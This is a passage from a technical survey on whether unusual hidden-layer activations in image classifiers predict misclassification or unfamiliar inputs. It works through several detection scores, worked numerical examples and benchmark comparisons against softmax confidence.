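The thesis *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* looks at individual neighbourhoods instead. One way to do this is to compare an image's nearest neighbours at two layers. If only two of its ten nearest neighbours at one layer are still among the ten nearest at another, the overlap is 20%. Another way is to estimate how densely the hidden states are packed around each image. With $N$ images, the density around image $i$ is

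$$\frac{k}{N V_i},$$

where $V_i$ is the volume of the ball that reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour. This volume grows with the $d$-th power of the ball's radius, where $d$ is the number of directions in which the states actually vary. That number is usually far smaller than the number of neurons. A group of similar images shows up as a peak in the density.

In ResNet152, a 152-layer network trained on ImageNet, the early layers remove structure that doesn't help with classification, and at layer 34 the density of activations has a single peak. At layer 97 there are two peaks, one for animals and one for objects. Peaks for the final classes appear only around layer 140. Most of the change in which inputs are neighbours happens in a few layers close to the output. During training, the network also learns to tell animals from objects before it learns the finer classes.

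This abrupt change seems to conflict with the steady rate in He and Su's law. This may be partly because the two measures respond differently to the same change. Suppose two classes have means at −1 and 1 on a single neuron, with a bell-shaped spread around each. When $D$ falls from 16 to 4, the share of inputs on the wrong side of the midpoint drops only from 40% to 31%. When it falls from 4 to 0.25, the share drops from 31% to 2%. A steady fall in $D$ can therefore leave neighbourhoods mixed for many layers before they separate by class. That separation would still take several layers. The thesis also reports a more gradual process in a vision transformer, where peaks appear by the middle of the network, so the timing evidently depends on the type of network.

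Which layer best separates the classes also depends on the classes themselves. *Representation Trajectories Matters* fitted a separate linear classifier to each recorded layer of six trained networks, for each of 12 image datasets. On satellite images, accuracy levelled off by the middle of nearly every network. On cars, flowers and aircraft, accuracy peaked around the last quarter of the layers in three transformers, but rose sharply at the final representation in CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text. The paper concludes that no single layer is best and that class information does not always increase with depth.

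That conclusion does not refute He and Su, because they tested networks on the classes those networks were trained to separate. The six networks had not learned most of these 12 sets of classes, and their last layers may have discarded details needed to tell the new classes apart. Hui and colleagues saw the same effect when they retrained collapsed networks on finer classes.

### When the answer settles

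For a single input, we can ask at which layer the network's answer becomes recognisable. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, find the training inputs nearest to it at each layer and take their most common label as that layer's guess $g_l(x)$. The *prediction depth* is the first layer from which every guess equals the network's final answer $\hat y$:

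$$\text{depth}(x) = \min\{\,l : g_m(x) = \hat y \text{ for all } m \ge l\,\}.$$

Suppose the guesses at six layers are dog, cat, dog, cat, cat and cat, and the network's final answer is cat. The prediction depth is 4. The cat guess at layer 2 does not count, because the guess at layer 3 is dog.

Baldock and colleagues found that a network classifies new inputs more accurately, on average, when their prediction depth is low. Calculating prediction depth does not require the input's true class, so a high value can be used as a warning that the network may have misclassified a new input.

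Prediction depth measures disagreement between layers, as did Lee's comparison of library networks, so an input can have a high prediction depth even when its activations are typical. For example, its hidden state could lie near the center of the dog activations at layer 3 and near the center of the cat activations at layer 4, and its distance score would be normal at both layers.

Layers can agree on a wrong answer. Some inputs look like members of another class, and the network can settle on that class early. Baldock and colleagues treat these as a different kind of difficult example from ambiguous inputs, for which the network settles on an answer late.

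In other errors, an early layer's activations indicate the right class, but the network's final output is wrong. *Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş, 2019) uses the term "overthinking" for any case in which a network could have given the right answer before its last layer. Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş added small classifiers at several internal layers of four types of network and trained them on three image datasets. In about half of the misclassifications, at least one internal classifier had given the right answer. Overthinking also wastes computation on inputs that the network gets right. By stopping as soon as an internal classifier was confident enough, they cut the average computation by more than half without losing accuracy.

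The figure of one half should be compared with chance, because several classifiers have several chances to be right. Six independent random guesses would include the right class 47% of the time with ten classes, but only 6% of the time with 100. Two of the three datasets have at least 100 classes, so luck can explain only part of the result. The figure is also calculated with knowledge of the correct class. Without that knowledge, correcting these errors would require knowing which layer to trust for each input, and early layers are wrong about many inputs that the final layer gets right. Kaya and colleagues therefore propose a score for how much the internal classifiers disagree with the final answer, which can be used to flag likely errors.

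*Representation Trajectories Matters* gives six examples of such errors, all on photographs of textures. Classifiers fitted to the layers of one transformer often recognised the texture at block 9 of 12 but confused it with a related texture at the end. A vote among four late blocks gave the right answer for all six. The researchers chose these examples from the errors that the vote corrected most clearly, so the examples show that the effect exists but not how common it is.

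Kamada and Ichimura (2016), in *Fine Tuning Method by using Knowledge Acquisition from Deep Belief Network*, recorded which neurons were active when a network confused cats and dogs in CIFAR-10. In the first two layers, misclassified cats activated the same neurons as correctly classified cats. From the third layer on, the paths separated, and misclassified cats ended with the same output pattern as correctly classified dogs. If this is typical, a misclassified input's activations in the late layers resemble those of correctly classified inputs from the class it is mistaken for. The evidence is thin, consisting of a few drawings of active neurons. Kamada and Ichimura also wrote six rules for switching neurons off, which raised test accuracy from 92.4% to 98.6%, but they appear to have derived the rules from errors on the same test set.

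### What the last hidden state can lose

In the toy network, two inputs can take different paths to the same hidden state. The second hidden layer computes $\text{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(h_3 - 1)$. The input (1, 2) has the first hidden state (0, 1, 2), and the input (0.5, 2.5) has (0, 2, 2). Both have the second hidden state (0, 1), because ReLU maps both −1 and −2 to 0. A detector can distinguish these inputs by their paths but not by their second-layer states alone.

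*Representation Trajectories Matters* states this in general terms. The KL divergence between the paths of ordinary inputs and the paths of unfamiliar ones splits into two parts:

$$\text{KL}_{\text{whole path}} = \text{KL}_{\text{last state}} + \text{KL}_{\text{earlier states, given the last}}.$$

The first part is the difference visible in the last hidden state. The second is the difference that remains among inputs with the same last hidden state. The second part can't be negative, so the path never contains less information than its endpoint. But it can be zero, for example if every layer can be reversed. Even if it is large, a practical detector may fail to find it.

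A trained network computes each full hidden state from the one before, so the complete path contains no information that its first state lacks. Later states can only make some of that information easier to read. A path score is useful if it picks up information that the final layers have discarded.

### Scores based on class reference points

One way to score an input's path is to compare it at every layer with a typical member of each class. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues choose these reference points from the training images and record the input's distance from each one at each layer. With ten classes and five layers, this gives a table of 50 distances. If an input started close to the cats and then jumped toward the dogs, the table would show the smallest distance switching from the cat reference point to the dog one.

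They use these distances to detect adversarial images, which tend to deviate from the reference points and follow different paths through the layers than authentic images do. They report very good detection of common attacks, but only when the attacker does not know about the detector. They also suggest that the same method could estimate confidence in any answer. Results on adversarial images are weak evidence for this, because an attacker has deliberately shifted those images' activations away from their usual path.

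*A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* reduces each layer to a single number. At layer $l$, let $z_l$ be the hidden state, $\mu_{l,y}$ the average state of class $y$ and $\sigma_y$ the softmax probability of that class. The layer's score is

$$d_l(x) = \sum_y \sigma_y(x)\,\|z_l\|\cos(z_l, \mu_{l,y}).$$

For each class, this is how far the hidden state extends in the direction of the class average. Likely classes count more. The path of an input is then the list of these numbers, including one for the output scores. The researchers divide each number by the largest value at that layer in the training set and average the results over the training inputs to get a reference path $\bar u$. The final score multiplies the new path $\bar\phi(x)$ by the reference path, layer by layer, and adds up the products:

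$$s(x) = \sum_l \bar\phi(x)_l\,\bar u_l.$$

A low score means the input is probably unfamiliar. Suppose the reference path is (0.5, 0.6, 0.8). An input with this path scores 1.25, and an input with the weaker path (0.4, 0.4, 0.3) scores 0.68.

The score is a weighted sum of how strongly the input activates the directions of its likely classes, although the paper presents it as a test of whether a path has the typical shape. The path (0.9, 0.6, 0.55) falls where the reference rises, yet it also scores 1.25. The path (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) scores 1.71, so it counts as more typical than the reference. The score would therefore detect the weak activations that Dietterich and Guyer describe, but not activations that are too large.

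The method still works well on several networks. On a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, it detected images from four other datasets with an average AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.930 for the best competing method and 0.828 for softmax confidence. On a vision transformer, it reached 0.868, while a Mahalanobis distance at the second-to-last layer reached 0.882. Replacing the method's layer score with a Mahalanobis distance raised its AUROC to 0.888.

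A comparison on a DenseNet (a convolutional network) isolates the benefit of using several layers:

| Unfamiliar images | Second-to-last layer only | Whole path |
|---|---|---|
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 0.952 | 0.928 |
| Scenes (SUN) | 0.900 | 0.921 |
| Places | 0.860 | 0.873 |
| Textures | 0.907 | 0.975 |
| Average | 0.905 | 0.924 |

Using the path helped most with textures and made results worse for plants and animals. The way the layers were combined also mattered. Measuring the Mahalanobis distance between a new input's layer scores and those of the training inputs gave an average of 0.801, worse than using a single layer.

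For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the path score detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.990, compared with 0.949 for a nearest-neighbour score. For CIFAR-100 images, which look much more like the training images, the AUROCs were 0.894 and 0.898 respectively. All these experiments test how well the scores detect images from other datasets and do not test whether they detect the network's own mistakes.

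### Class routes and surprise

The functional method compares every input with one reference path. *Representation Trajectories Matters* gives each class its own. The researchers average the hidden states of a class at every layer and call the resulting sequence $\mu_1^c, \dots, \mu_L^c$ the *class route*. An input's deviation from the route at layer $l$ is

$$r_l = z_l - \mu_l^c.$$

Each step of the path then splits into a part that the whole class shares and a part specific to the input:

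$$z_{l+1} - z_l = (\mu_{l+1}^c - \mu_l^c) + (r_{l+1} - r_l).$$

Take a network with one neuron per layer and two inputs, P and Q, that end at the same value:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class route | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Input P | 1.5 | 4 | 7 |
| Input Q | 3 | 2 | 7 |

The class moves up by 2 in the first step. P moves up by 2.5, so its individual part is 0.5. Q moves down by 1, so its individual part is −3. At the last layer both inputs deviate from the route by 1, so a score based only on that layer would be the same for both.

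The surprise score measures how unpredictable the deviations are. The researchers train a small network to predict each deviation $r_{l+1}$ from the previous one, using only ordinary images. For a new input they compare the prediction $\hat r_{l+1}$ with the actual deviation and divide the squared error for each coordinate $d$ by its usual size $\hat\sigma^2_{l,d}$:

$$\text{surprise}(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{L-1} \sum_d \frac{(r_{l+1,d} - \hat r_{l+1,d})^2}{\hat\sigma^2_{l,d}}.$$

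Suppose the predictor has learned that deviations usually stay the same from one layer to the next, with a typical squared error of 0.25. P's deviations are 0.5, 1 and 1, so the predictions are off by 0.5 and 0, giving a surprise of 1. Q's deviations are 2, −1 and 1, so the predictions are off by 3 and 2, giving a surprise of 52.

A new image has no class label, so the method compares its path with the route of the class whose average final state is nearest. For a misclassified image, this will usually be the wrong class, since a network's prediction mostly matches the class with the nearest average. A handwritten 4 misclassified as a 9 would be compared with the route of the nines. Its deviations from that route might be unusual if it followed the path of other fours until the late layers, but they would probably look normal if it resembled a 9 from the start. The paper does not test which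 case is more common.

The researchers add the surprise score to Mahalanobis++, the distance computed from hidden states of length 1. With both scores standardised on ordinary images, the combination is

$$\text{score} = M + 0.3\,(T - aM - b),$$

where $M$ is the Mahalanobis++ score and $T$ the surprise. The expression $aM + b$ is the surprise that one would expect from $M$ alone, so only the unexpected part counts. They fixed the weight of 0.3 in advance. A later check found an average benefit for every weight from 0.1 to 1, but larger weights also made the worst cases worse.

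Subtracting the class route helps only slightly in this combination. In a test on four networks with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, FPR95 was 17.7% with raw hidden states and 17.2% with deviations from the class route. Subtraction helped a related path detector without Mahalanobis++ much more, lowering its FPR95 from 46.1% to 38.1% on five networks with ImageNet as the ordinary data. Subtracting one overall average per layer, regardless of class, did not help.

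### Shuffled images and the direction of depth

A path score assumes that an input's states at successive layers are related. To check this, the researchers used a linear formula to predict an input's deviation at each layer from its deviation at the previous layer. In the control, they replaced the previous layer's deviation with that of a different image. This kept the set of states at each layer the same but broke the link between layers.

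The comparison covered eight networks and two datasets, and the matched paths did better in all 16 cases. The formula explained between 30% and 77% of the variance in the next deviation when the images matched, and none of it when they did not. Predictions improved when the formula used two previous layers and got worse when it predicted several layers ahead.

This result is unsurprising, because each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, and many of these networks add each update to the existing state. Paths were most predictable in the five plain transformers, where the researchers recorded every block. In the other three networks, they recorded only a few widely spaced stages. The control confirms that an image's individual deviation persists through the network, but it doesn't show whether that deviation is related to errors.

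The researchers then predicted in the opposite direction, from later layers to earlier ones. This was easier in every case, with all five types of predictor they tried. At first sight this is odd, since the network computes forwards. They give a simple example of how it can happen. Let $X$ be a random number from a bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose two successive states are

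$$z_l = (X, 0), \qquad z_{l+1} = (X,\ X^2 - 1).$$

A linear formula recovers the earlier state perfectly from the later one because the later state still contains $X$. A linear formula that predicts the later state from the earlier one cannot produce the square of $X$, so it explains only a third of the variance. Backward prediction can therefore be easier because of the predictor's limits, which does not mean that the computation runs backwards.

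Performance also stayed consistent when they rearranged the layers in a fixed order. They conclude that depth has no privileged forward direction in these data, even though successive states are clearly linked. The order might still carry some information. Testing this would require comparing the method with an equally powerful one that receives the same states as an unordered set.

More complex predictors that used the whole preceding path did not consistently improve detection. Adding the average of all earlier deviations lowered FPR95 by only 0.34 percentage points across four networks. Pairs of neighbouring layers therefore contain most of the information the score uses.

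### Detecting unfamiliar images

The main test in *Representation Trajectories Matters* covers 38 networks and the five datasets of OpenOOD. On MNIST, the existing scores were already almost perfect, which leaves 152 comparisons. The paper follows the evaluation of Müller and Hein, so FPR95 is presumably the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary ones. Adding surprise to Mahalanobis++ lowered it in 131 of the 152 cases, by 4.33 percentage points on average. The average drop for each dataset, calculated from the paper's results, varies greatly:

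| Ordinary images | Networks with lower FPR95 | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38 of 38 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 of 38 | 9.3 |
| ImageNet-200 | 28 of 38 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet-1K | 27 of 38 | 1.6 |

The ImageNet results deserve more weight than they get in the overall average. The researchers used 38 public networks unchanged, most of them trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. Most of the networks had therefore never learned to classify the images used as the "ordinary" reference set in the CIFAR comparisons. The ImageNet comparisons are closer to normal use, in which a classifier receives images from the same source as its training data, and the gain there is small.

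Other differences could also contribute to the gap. The class routes usually came from 1,000 images per class for CIFAR-10 but only 50 for ImageNet, so the ImageNet routes are less precise. Results on ImageNet-1K also varied by network type. All 14 plain vision transformers improved, and the 11 networks that got worse were convolutional networks or Swin transformers, for which the researchers recorded only the ends of stages. For one Swin transformer, FPR95 rose from 28.2% to 33.5%.

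The improvement depends on which second score is added. In a smaller test with 12 networks and two datasets, adding surprise to Mahalanobis++ lowered FPR95 by 3.40 points, adding the relative Mahalanobis distance lowered it by 3.12, and adding random noise raised it by 0.79. When the score already included the relative distance, adding surprise lowered FPR95 by another 2.71 points, so the path contains some evidence that these two last-layer distances miss. Adding surprise takes only about a third of a millisecond per image on a graphics card.

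The gains depended on how unfamiliar the images were. The table gives the average FPR95 before and after adding surprise, over the same 152 combinations of network and dataset:

| Last-layer score | Near images | Far images |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 42.9% → 40.8% | 24.8% → 19.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 43.6% → 38.0% | 24.1% → 13.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 51.9% → 46.6% | 29.2% → 18.5% |

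Far images differ from ordinary ones in both basic visual features and content, so their paths diverge more visibly. The researchers explain that a network often confidently assigns a near image to a plausible class, and the image then follows that class's usual path.

The same explanation suggests that surprise would detect confident mistakes poorly, since an ordinary misclassified image also ends up in a plausible class. The paper says that confidence scores are better suited to finding a network's own errors, but it reports no experiment on this. Its detection results show only that paths help identify unfamiliar images.

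### Correcting answers with the path

*Representation Trajectories Matter* also tests whether using the path improves classification. For each step between layers, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict the true class from the update $z_{l+1} - z_l$. They combined the best of these with a linear classifier on the final state and chose all settings using validation images. The comparison covers six networks and 12 datasets.

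The combination was more accurate in 71 of 72 cases, by 4.41 percentage points on average. In the other case, accuracy fell from 92.68% to 92.60%. Gains were largest where classes differ in small details. One transformer improved from 59.1% to 75.1% at recognising car models, but only from 96.8% to 97.4% on CIFAR-10. The researchers suggest that the final state keeps the broad category but compresses details of parts and texture, which earlier layers still contain.

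This is good evidence that the path contains information about the true class that a linear classifier cannot extract from the last hidden state, but weaker evidence about the errors of an ordinary trained classifier. The networks were frozen, and most had learned other classes, so their final states were not optimised for these tasks. A classifier whose layers were all trained on car models might keep the relevant details in its last hidden state.

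The updates between layers also account for only a small part of the gain, most of which comes from using several layers. When the researchers used each layer's hidden states instead of the updates, four of the six networks lost between 0.63 and 1.39 points, and the other two changed by at most 0.25.

Two further tests kept the classes the same but changed the images. On CIFAR-100 images with added noise, blur or similar damage, the combination raised average accuracy from 61.9% to 63.8%. A control that combined two classifiers on the final state added 0.24 points. When the images changed style, for example from photographs to sketches, the average gain over this control was 3.01 points on one dataset and 0.65 on another. With CLIP, the combination did slightly worse than the control on both. In all these tests, the classifiers learned from labelled examples which patterns in the path indicate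 each class, so the gains do not depend on the path being unusual.

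## How well unusual activations predict misclassification

Misclassified inputs tend to have somewhat unusual activations, but the difference is often small. Most of the studies that found it did not check whether softmax confidence would have caught the same mistakes. Where researchers did check, confidence usually predicted mistakes at least as well as activations did.

### Errors on a map of hidden states

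Pardo and colleagues mapped the hidden states of two small classifiers and looked at where the misclassified images fell on the maps. The first classifier had 12 hidden layers of 200 neurons each and was 96.57% accurate on MNIST test digits. The second was a convolutional network that was 76.2% accurate on CIFAR-10. For each digit image, they joined the hidden states of all 12 layers into one list of 2,400 values. For the CIFAR-10 network, they used only the three fully connected layers, which have 1,536 neurons in total, so its map doesn't cover the convolutional layers.

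Each list was then compressed to two numbers by an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer, here of two neurons. Training lowers $\frac12\|\hat h - h\|^2$, where $h$ is the list of activations and $\hat h$ is its reconstruction, plus a term that pushes the compressed values toward a bell-shaped distribution around zero. Each image becomes a point in a plane, and images with similar hidden states tend to land close together.

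Another small network, the error estimator, takes the two map coordinates and predicts how far off the classifier's output is for that image. The quantity it predicts is

$$e = \tfrac12\|y-\hat y\|^2,$$

where $y$ has a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class, and $\hat y$ contains the classifier's outputs. If the true class gets 0.9 and all the others get 0, the error is 0.005. If a wrong class gets 1 and the true class gets 0, the error is 1. The estimator works with the base-10 logarithm of $e$, which is −2.3 in the first case and 0 in the second.

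On the map, each digit formed a cluster, and the misclassified digits tended to lie in the gaps between clusters. One handwritten 4 that the network classified as a 2 produced weak activations and landed between the fours and the twos. A 6 that the network classified as a 4 activated both the neurons that normally respond to sixes and those that normally respond to fours, and it landed halfway between the two clusters. Pardo and colleagues suspect that the position and small size of the digit's loop contributed to the error.

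In both examples the hidden states lie between two classes, where the output layer probably gives both classes similar scores. The network's confidence might therefore have been low for the same images, but Pardo and colleagues did not compare that confidence with the map.

Pardo and colleagues compared the estimated errors of correctly and incorrectly classified test images. On MNIST, the estimate was on average 100 to 1,000 times higher for misclassified digits. On CIFAR-10, the two groups overlapped more. Many cat images fell among the dog images and vice versa, and the estimator gave some of these mistakes low values. Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that an image whose activations cross fully into another class's region will look correctly classified. They published the distributions of the estimates but no recall, precision or AUROC, which makes their estimator hard to compare with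 other detectors.

The estimator learned which parts of the map are risky from the classifier's own training errors, so its score reflects those errors rather than how unusual an activation is. It can predict a high error rate in a region shared by thousands of cats and dogs, even though activations there are typical. The MNIST result is therefore good evidence that hidden states contain information about errors, but weaker evidence that errors accompany unusual activations.

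The map can also distort distances. In a fully collapsed network, the ten class means in the last hidden layer are all equally far apart. At most three points can be equally far apart on a flat map, so some classes have to appear closer together than others. A point between two clusters on the map may not lie between them in the full set of activations.

### Noise and attacks on the map

Pardo and colleagues also tracked how noise moved images across the map. They made 200 copies of one handwritten 1 and added random noise to each. As the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0 to 0.3, the copies drifted away from the original point, and the network mistook some of them for twos and fours. The researchers then trained an identical network on digits with varying amounts of noise, up to a standard deviation of 1. Its hidden states moved much less, and its errors were less serious. This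 fits the claim that errors accompany departures from usual activations, but the test used only one digit, and the errors came from added noise.

The second experiment altered six CIFAR-10 test images in 100 small steps, each pushing the network toward a chosen wrong class. When an attack succeeded, the image's point moved from its original cluster to the target's cluster, and the points often followed similar routes in different attacks. The attacks easily made the network classify a white car as a ship, a plane or a truck, but failed to make it classify the car as a bird, a deer, a dog or a horse.

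The points crossed regions of high estimated error on the way to the target's cluster, and Pardo and colleagues suggest that a detector could catch attacks there. But a monitor normally receives only the finished image, which may already lie in that cluster.

### Agreement with the predicted class, layer by layer

Annett, Andersen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks Through Neural Activations*, analyzed each layer separately. They fine-tuned two public image networks, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, on part of ImageNet and used UMAP to reduce each layer's hidden states to two dimensions. At every layer, they then calculated each class's average position, using only images the network had classified correctly.

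For a new image, they check at each layer $i$ whether the nearest class average is that of the predicted class. If it is, $a_i$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The score is a weighted average,

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where the weight $w_i$ depends on the layer, because disagreement near the output seemed to be a strong sign of an attack. Suppose four layers have the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4. An image that agrees with the prediction only at the last two layers scores 0.7, while an image that agrees only at the first two scores 0.3 and looks more suspicious.

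In the plots, correctly classified images moved closer to the average of their predicted class from layer to layer, while adversarial images tended to move away from it. On test sets that were half ordinary and half adversarial images, the score had an AUROC of 0.74 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.66 for the simpler FGSM attack.

The baseline, which used the network's output probabilities, had AUROCs of 0.0067 and 0.085. Annett and colleagues explain that it was likely to do worse than guessing. But an AUROC close to zero means the score separates the two groups very well and ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing the baseline's ranking would give AUROCs of 0.993 and 0.915, far better than the hidden-state score. If the published figures are correct, the output probabilities contained more information about these attacks than the layer-by-layer comparison.

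Annett and colleagues say they also tested the method on misclassified ImageNet images, but they don't report those results separately, so their numbers provide almost no information about ordinary mistakes.

### Rare co-activations

Myllyaho, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2022), in *Node co-activations as a means of error detection*, looked for pairs of neurons that rarely activate together. For neurons $n$ and $m$, they define the co-activation rate on the training images as

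$$\text{rate}(n,m) = \frac{\text{images that activate both } n \text{ and } m}{\text{images that activate } n}.$$

If $n$ is active on 200 training images and $m$ is active on 6 of those, rate$(n,m)$ is 3%. The order of the neurons matters. If $m$ is active on 60 images in total, rate$(m,n)$ is 10%. The count for a new image is the number of pairs of active neurons whose rate is below a threshold, such as 5%. A high count means the image activated many combinations that were rare in training.

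They trained four networks on Fashion-MNIST, leaving one class out of the training data each time, to compare test images that were correctly classified, misclassified images of known classes, and images of the missing class. The table gives the median number of rare co-activations per image in the three convolutional networks at the 5% threshold. Any value above zero counts as active.

| Class missing from training | Correct | Misclassified | Missing class |
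|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle boots | 9,380 | 13,811 | 85,318 |
| Ankle boots, with no output for them | 4,547 | 7,165 | 49,563 |
| Shirts | 11,702 | 11,950 | 15,506 |

In the two networks that had never seen ankle boots, misclassified images had significantly more rare co-activations than correctly classified ones, but the gap was small compared with that for ankle boots. The means were even closer than the medians. In the first network, the mean was 39,026 for correctly classified images and 40,490 for misclassified ones, and the highest count, 739,477, belonged to a correctly classified image.

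In the network trained without shirts, correctly classified and misclassified images did not differ significantly, and the average was lower for the misclassified ones. The shirts also stood out much less than the ankle boots had, probably because they resemble pullovers, coats and T-shirts, which were in the training data.

The first network's medians limit how useful the count could be. The network classified 8,265 images of known classes correctly and 735 incorrectly. A threshold of 9,380 would flag about 4,130 of the correctly classified images, or half of them. Even if it also flagged all 735 errors, only 15% of the flagged images would be errors, compared with 8% if images were flagged at random.

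The fourth network had only fully connected layers and about 200 neurons, and rare co-activations hardly ever occurred in it. At the same settings, 2.6% of misclassified images had one, compared with 1.6% of correctly classified images, but the difference was not significant. As an error detector, the count of rare co-activations would have an AUROC of 0.505, which is close to chance.

Myllyaho and colleagues conclude that the method could help detect a gradual change in the incoming data, but they doubt that it can flag single errors. One possible reason they give is that they calculated the co-activation rates on all the training images, including those the network gets wrong, so combinations that lead to errors may have counted as normal. Another is that they gave every rare pair the same weight, although some pairs may indicate errors better than others. They did not compare the counts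 with softmax confidence.

### What a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss

Rare co-activations were much better at identifying a new class than at identifying mistakes. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues asked how many mistakes a detector would catch if it recognised unfamiliar images perfectly. They could simulate this detector because they knew the source of each test image.

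In one example, a network was 93.7% accurate on CIFAR-10 test images and 80.4% accurate on brightened copies of them. With 10,000 images in each set, it would make 630 errors on the originals and 1,960 on the copies. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would flag all the copies and none of the originals. It would catch 1,960 of the 2,590 errors, a recall of 76%, but only about 20% of the images it flagged would be misclassified.

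Guérin and colleagues repeated this for 54 combinations of network and test data, using two kinds of network and three sets of familiar images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers). The unfamiliar images either showed new classes or were brightened, blurred, pixelated or adversarial versions of the familiar ones. With new classes, every warning was correct, but the median recall was below 0.93 because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. For altered and adversarial images, recall was lower and many warnings were false.

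They also compared six real monitors. Two of them, the Mahalanobis distance and the boxes of Henzinger and colleagues, use hidden states. The other four use the class scores. They are softmax confidence and the *energy score* (the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the class scores), each with and without ReAct, a technique that first clips the largest activations in the last hidden layer.

The box monitor had the highest recall for errors but not for unfamiliar images, and the benefit of clipping was clearest for errors. A researcher who chose a monitor by its results on unfamiliar images could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors. The error tests combine ordinary errors with errors on altered, adversarial and new images, so they do not show which monitor is best for ordinary errors alone.

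Guérin and colleagues also tested a simple improvement to box monitors, which was to build the boxes from correctly classified training images only. A ResNet-34 misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but in a two-dimensional map many of these were outliers that made the boxes much larger. Leaving out misclassified images raised average recall for errors from 0.75 to 0.77, and precision stayed at about 0.68. The gain is small but consistent, and it supports excluding misclassified training inputs, as Cheng and colleagues and Henzinger and colleagues did.

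Some later work judges monitors by how well they detect a network's errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) considers a monitor good if it rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones, wherever the inputs come from. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* points out that researchers can use many detectors of unfamiliar inputs for this task without modifying them, as long as they score them differently.

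### Hidden-state distance against softmax confidence

In the broadest comparison with softmax confidence, Jaeger and colleagues benchmarked a dozen alternatives. They tested one of these, the Mahalanobis distance, and softmax confidence on the same kind of network, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

The table gives the AURC multiplied by 1,000, and lower values are better. "Shifted" images belong to the known classes, but they show new subtypes, come from a new source or contain damage such as noise and blur.

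| Dataset | Ordinary, softmax | Ordinary, Mahalanobis | Shifted, softmax | Shifted, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife camera photographs | 86.1 | 188 | 70.6 | 170 |
| ImageNet animals and objects in 13 groups | 1.89 | 4.71 | 105 | 159 |
| Tissue samples | 0.09 | 1.23 | 62.5 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2 | 21.4 | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 1.48 | 9.77 | 16.0 |
| House numbers | 4.02 | 5.21 | not tested | not tested |

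Softmax confidence did better than the Mahalanobis distance in every row for ordinary and shifted images. The Mahalanobis distance did better only in some tests on images of new classes. For a house-number classifier trained without 40% of the digit classes, its AURC was 124, against 147 for softmax confidence. For wildlife photographs of new species, it was worse, at 360 against 267. Jaeger and colleagues removed ordinary misclassifications from the new-class tests, so these results measure only how well each score separates correctly classified images from images of unknown classes.

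Training a predictor on labelled answers did not reliably help either. In a convolutional network classifying tissue samples, ConfidNet, the add-on that estimates the probability of the true class, had roughly half the AURC of softmax confidence (5.04 versus 10.1). On wildlife photographs, however, its AURC was 143, compared with 62.3 for softmax confidence. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method they tested beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures.

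A score can also be used to estimate the probability that an answer is right. Jaeger and colleagues converted the distances into probabilities with a fitted curve, and these probabilities were competitive with softmax confidence in *calibration*. Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, answers given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. A score can be well calibrated on average and still be worse than another at telling right answers from wrong ones.

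### A rounding error in the baseline

Rounding can make softmax confidence look worse at predicting misclassification than it is. Computers usually store each number in 32 bits, which rounds any probability extremely close to 1 to exactly 1. With two classes, a gap of 18 between the class scores and a gap of 25 both give a confidence of exactly 1, so the two answers can't be ranked by confidence even though the second is more certain.

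Rounding errors affect accurate networks the most because these networks give so many answers with very high confidence. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found rounding errors in 82% of cases at 32 bits and in 2% at 64 bits. The higher precision raised the AUROC for errors from 0.859 to 0.949 and lowered the AURC from 3.48 to 0.95.

This is enough to change which method looks better. The Mahalanobis distance had an AURC of 1.48 on the same dataset, so it would have appeared better than softmax confidence at 32 bits, but it is clearly worse at 64 bits. Any reported advantage over softmax confidence in a highly accurate network is therefore doubtful unless the researchers used higher precision or scaled the class scores down first.

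### Can activations add to confidence?

A departure score that detects errors less well than softmax confidence can still be useful alongside it if it catches errors that confidence misses. Suppose a network makes 100 errors and, for the same number of false alarms, softmax confidence catches 80 of them and a departure score catches 50. The departure score adds nothing if all 50 are among the 80, but if 15 of them are errors that confidence missed, the two scores together would catch 95, although they would also raise more false alarms. The benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues shows that the Mahalanobis distance is a poor replacement for softmax confidence on known classes, but it does not test the two in combination.

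SIRC builds on this idea by supplementing softmax confidence with other information. According to *VOLTA* (2026), it matched or beat softmax confidence across various datasets and types of network. However, the task was to separate unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones, so the result does not show whether the extra information helps detect familiar images that the network misclassifies.

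The most direct recent attempt to use hidden states for all these tasks is Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*. Their method, MACS, first compresses the input to each chosen layer, keeping the directions that have the most influence on the layer's output. It then groups the compressed training states into Gaussian clusters. If $\gamma_i(v)$ is the weighted density of cluster $i$ at a new compressed state $v$, the state's membership in that cluster is

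$$m_i = \frac{\gamma_i(v)}{\sum_j \gamma_j(v)}.$$

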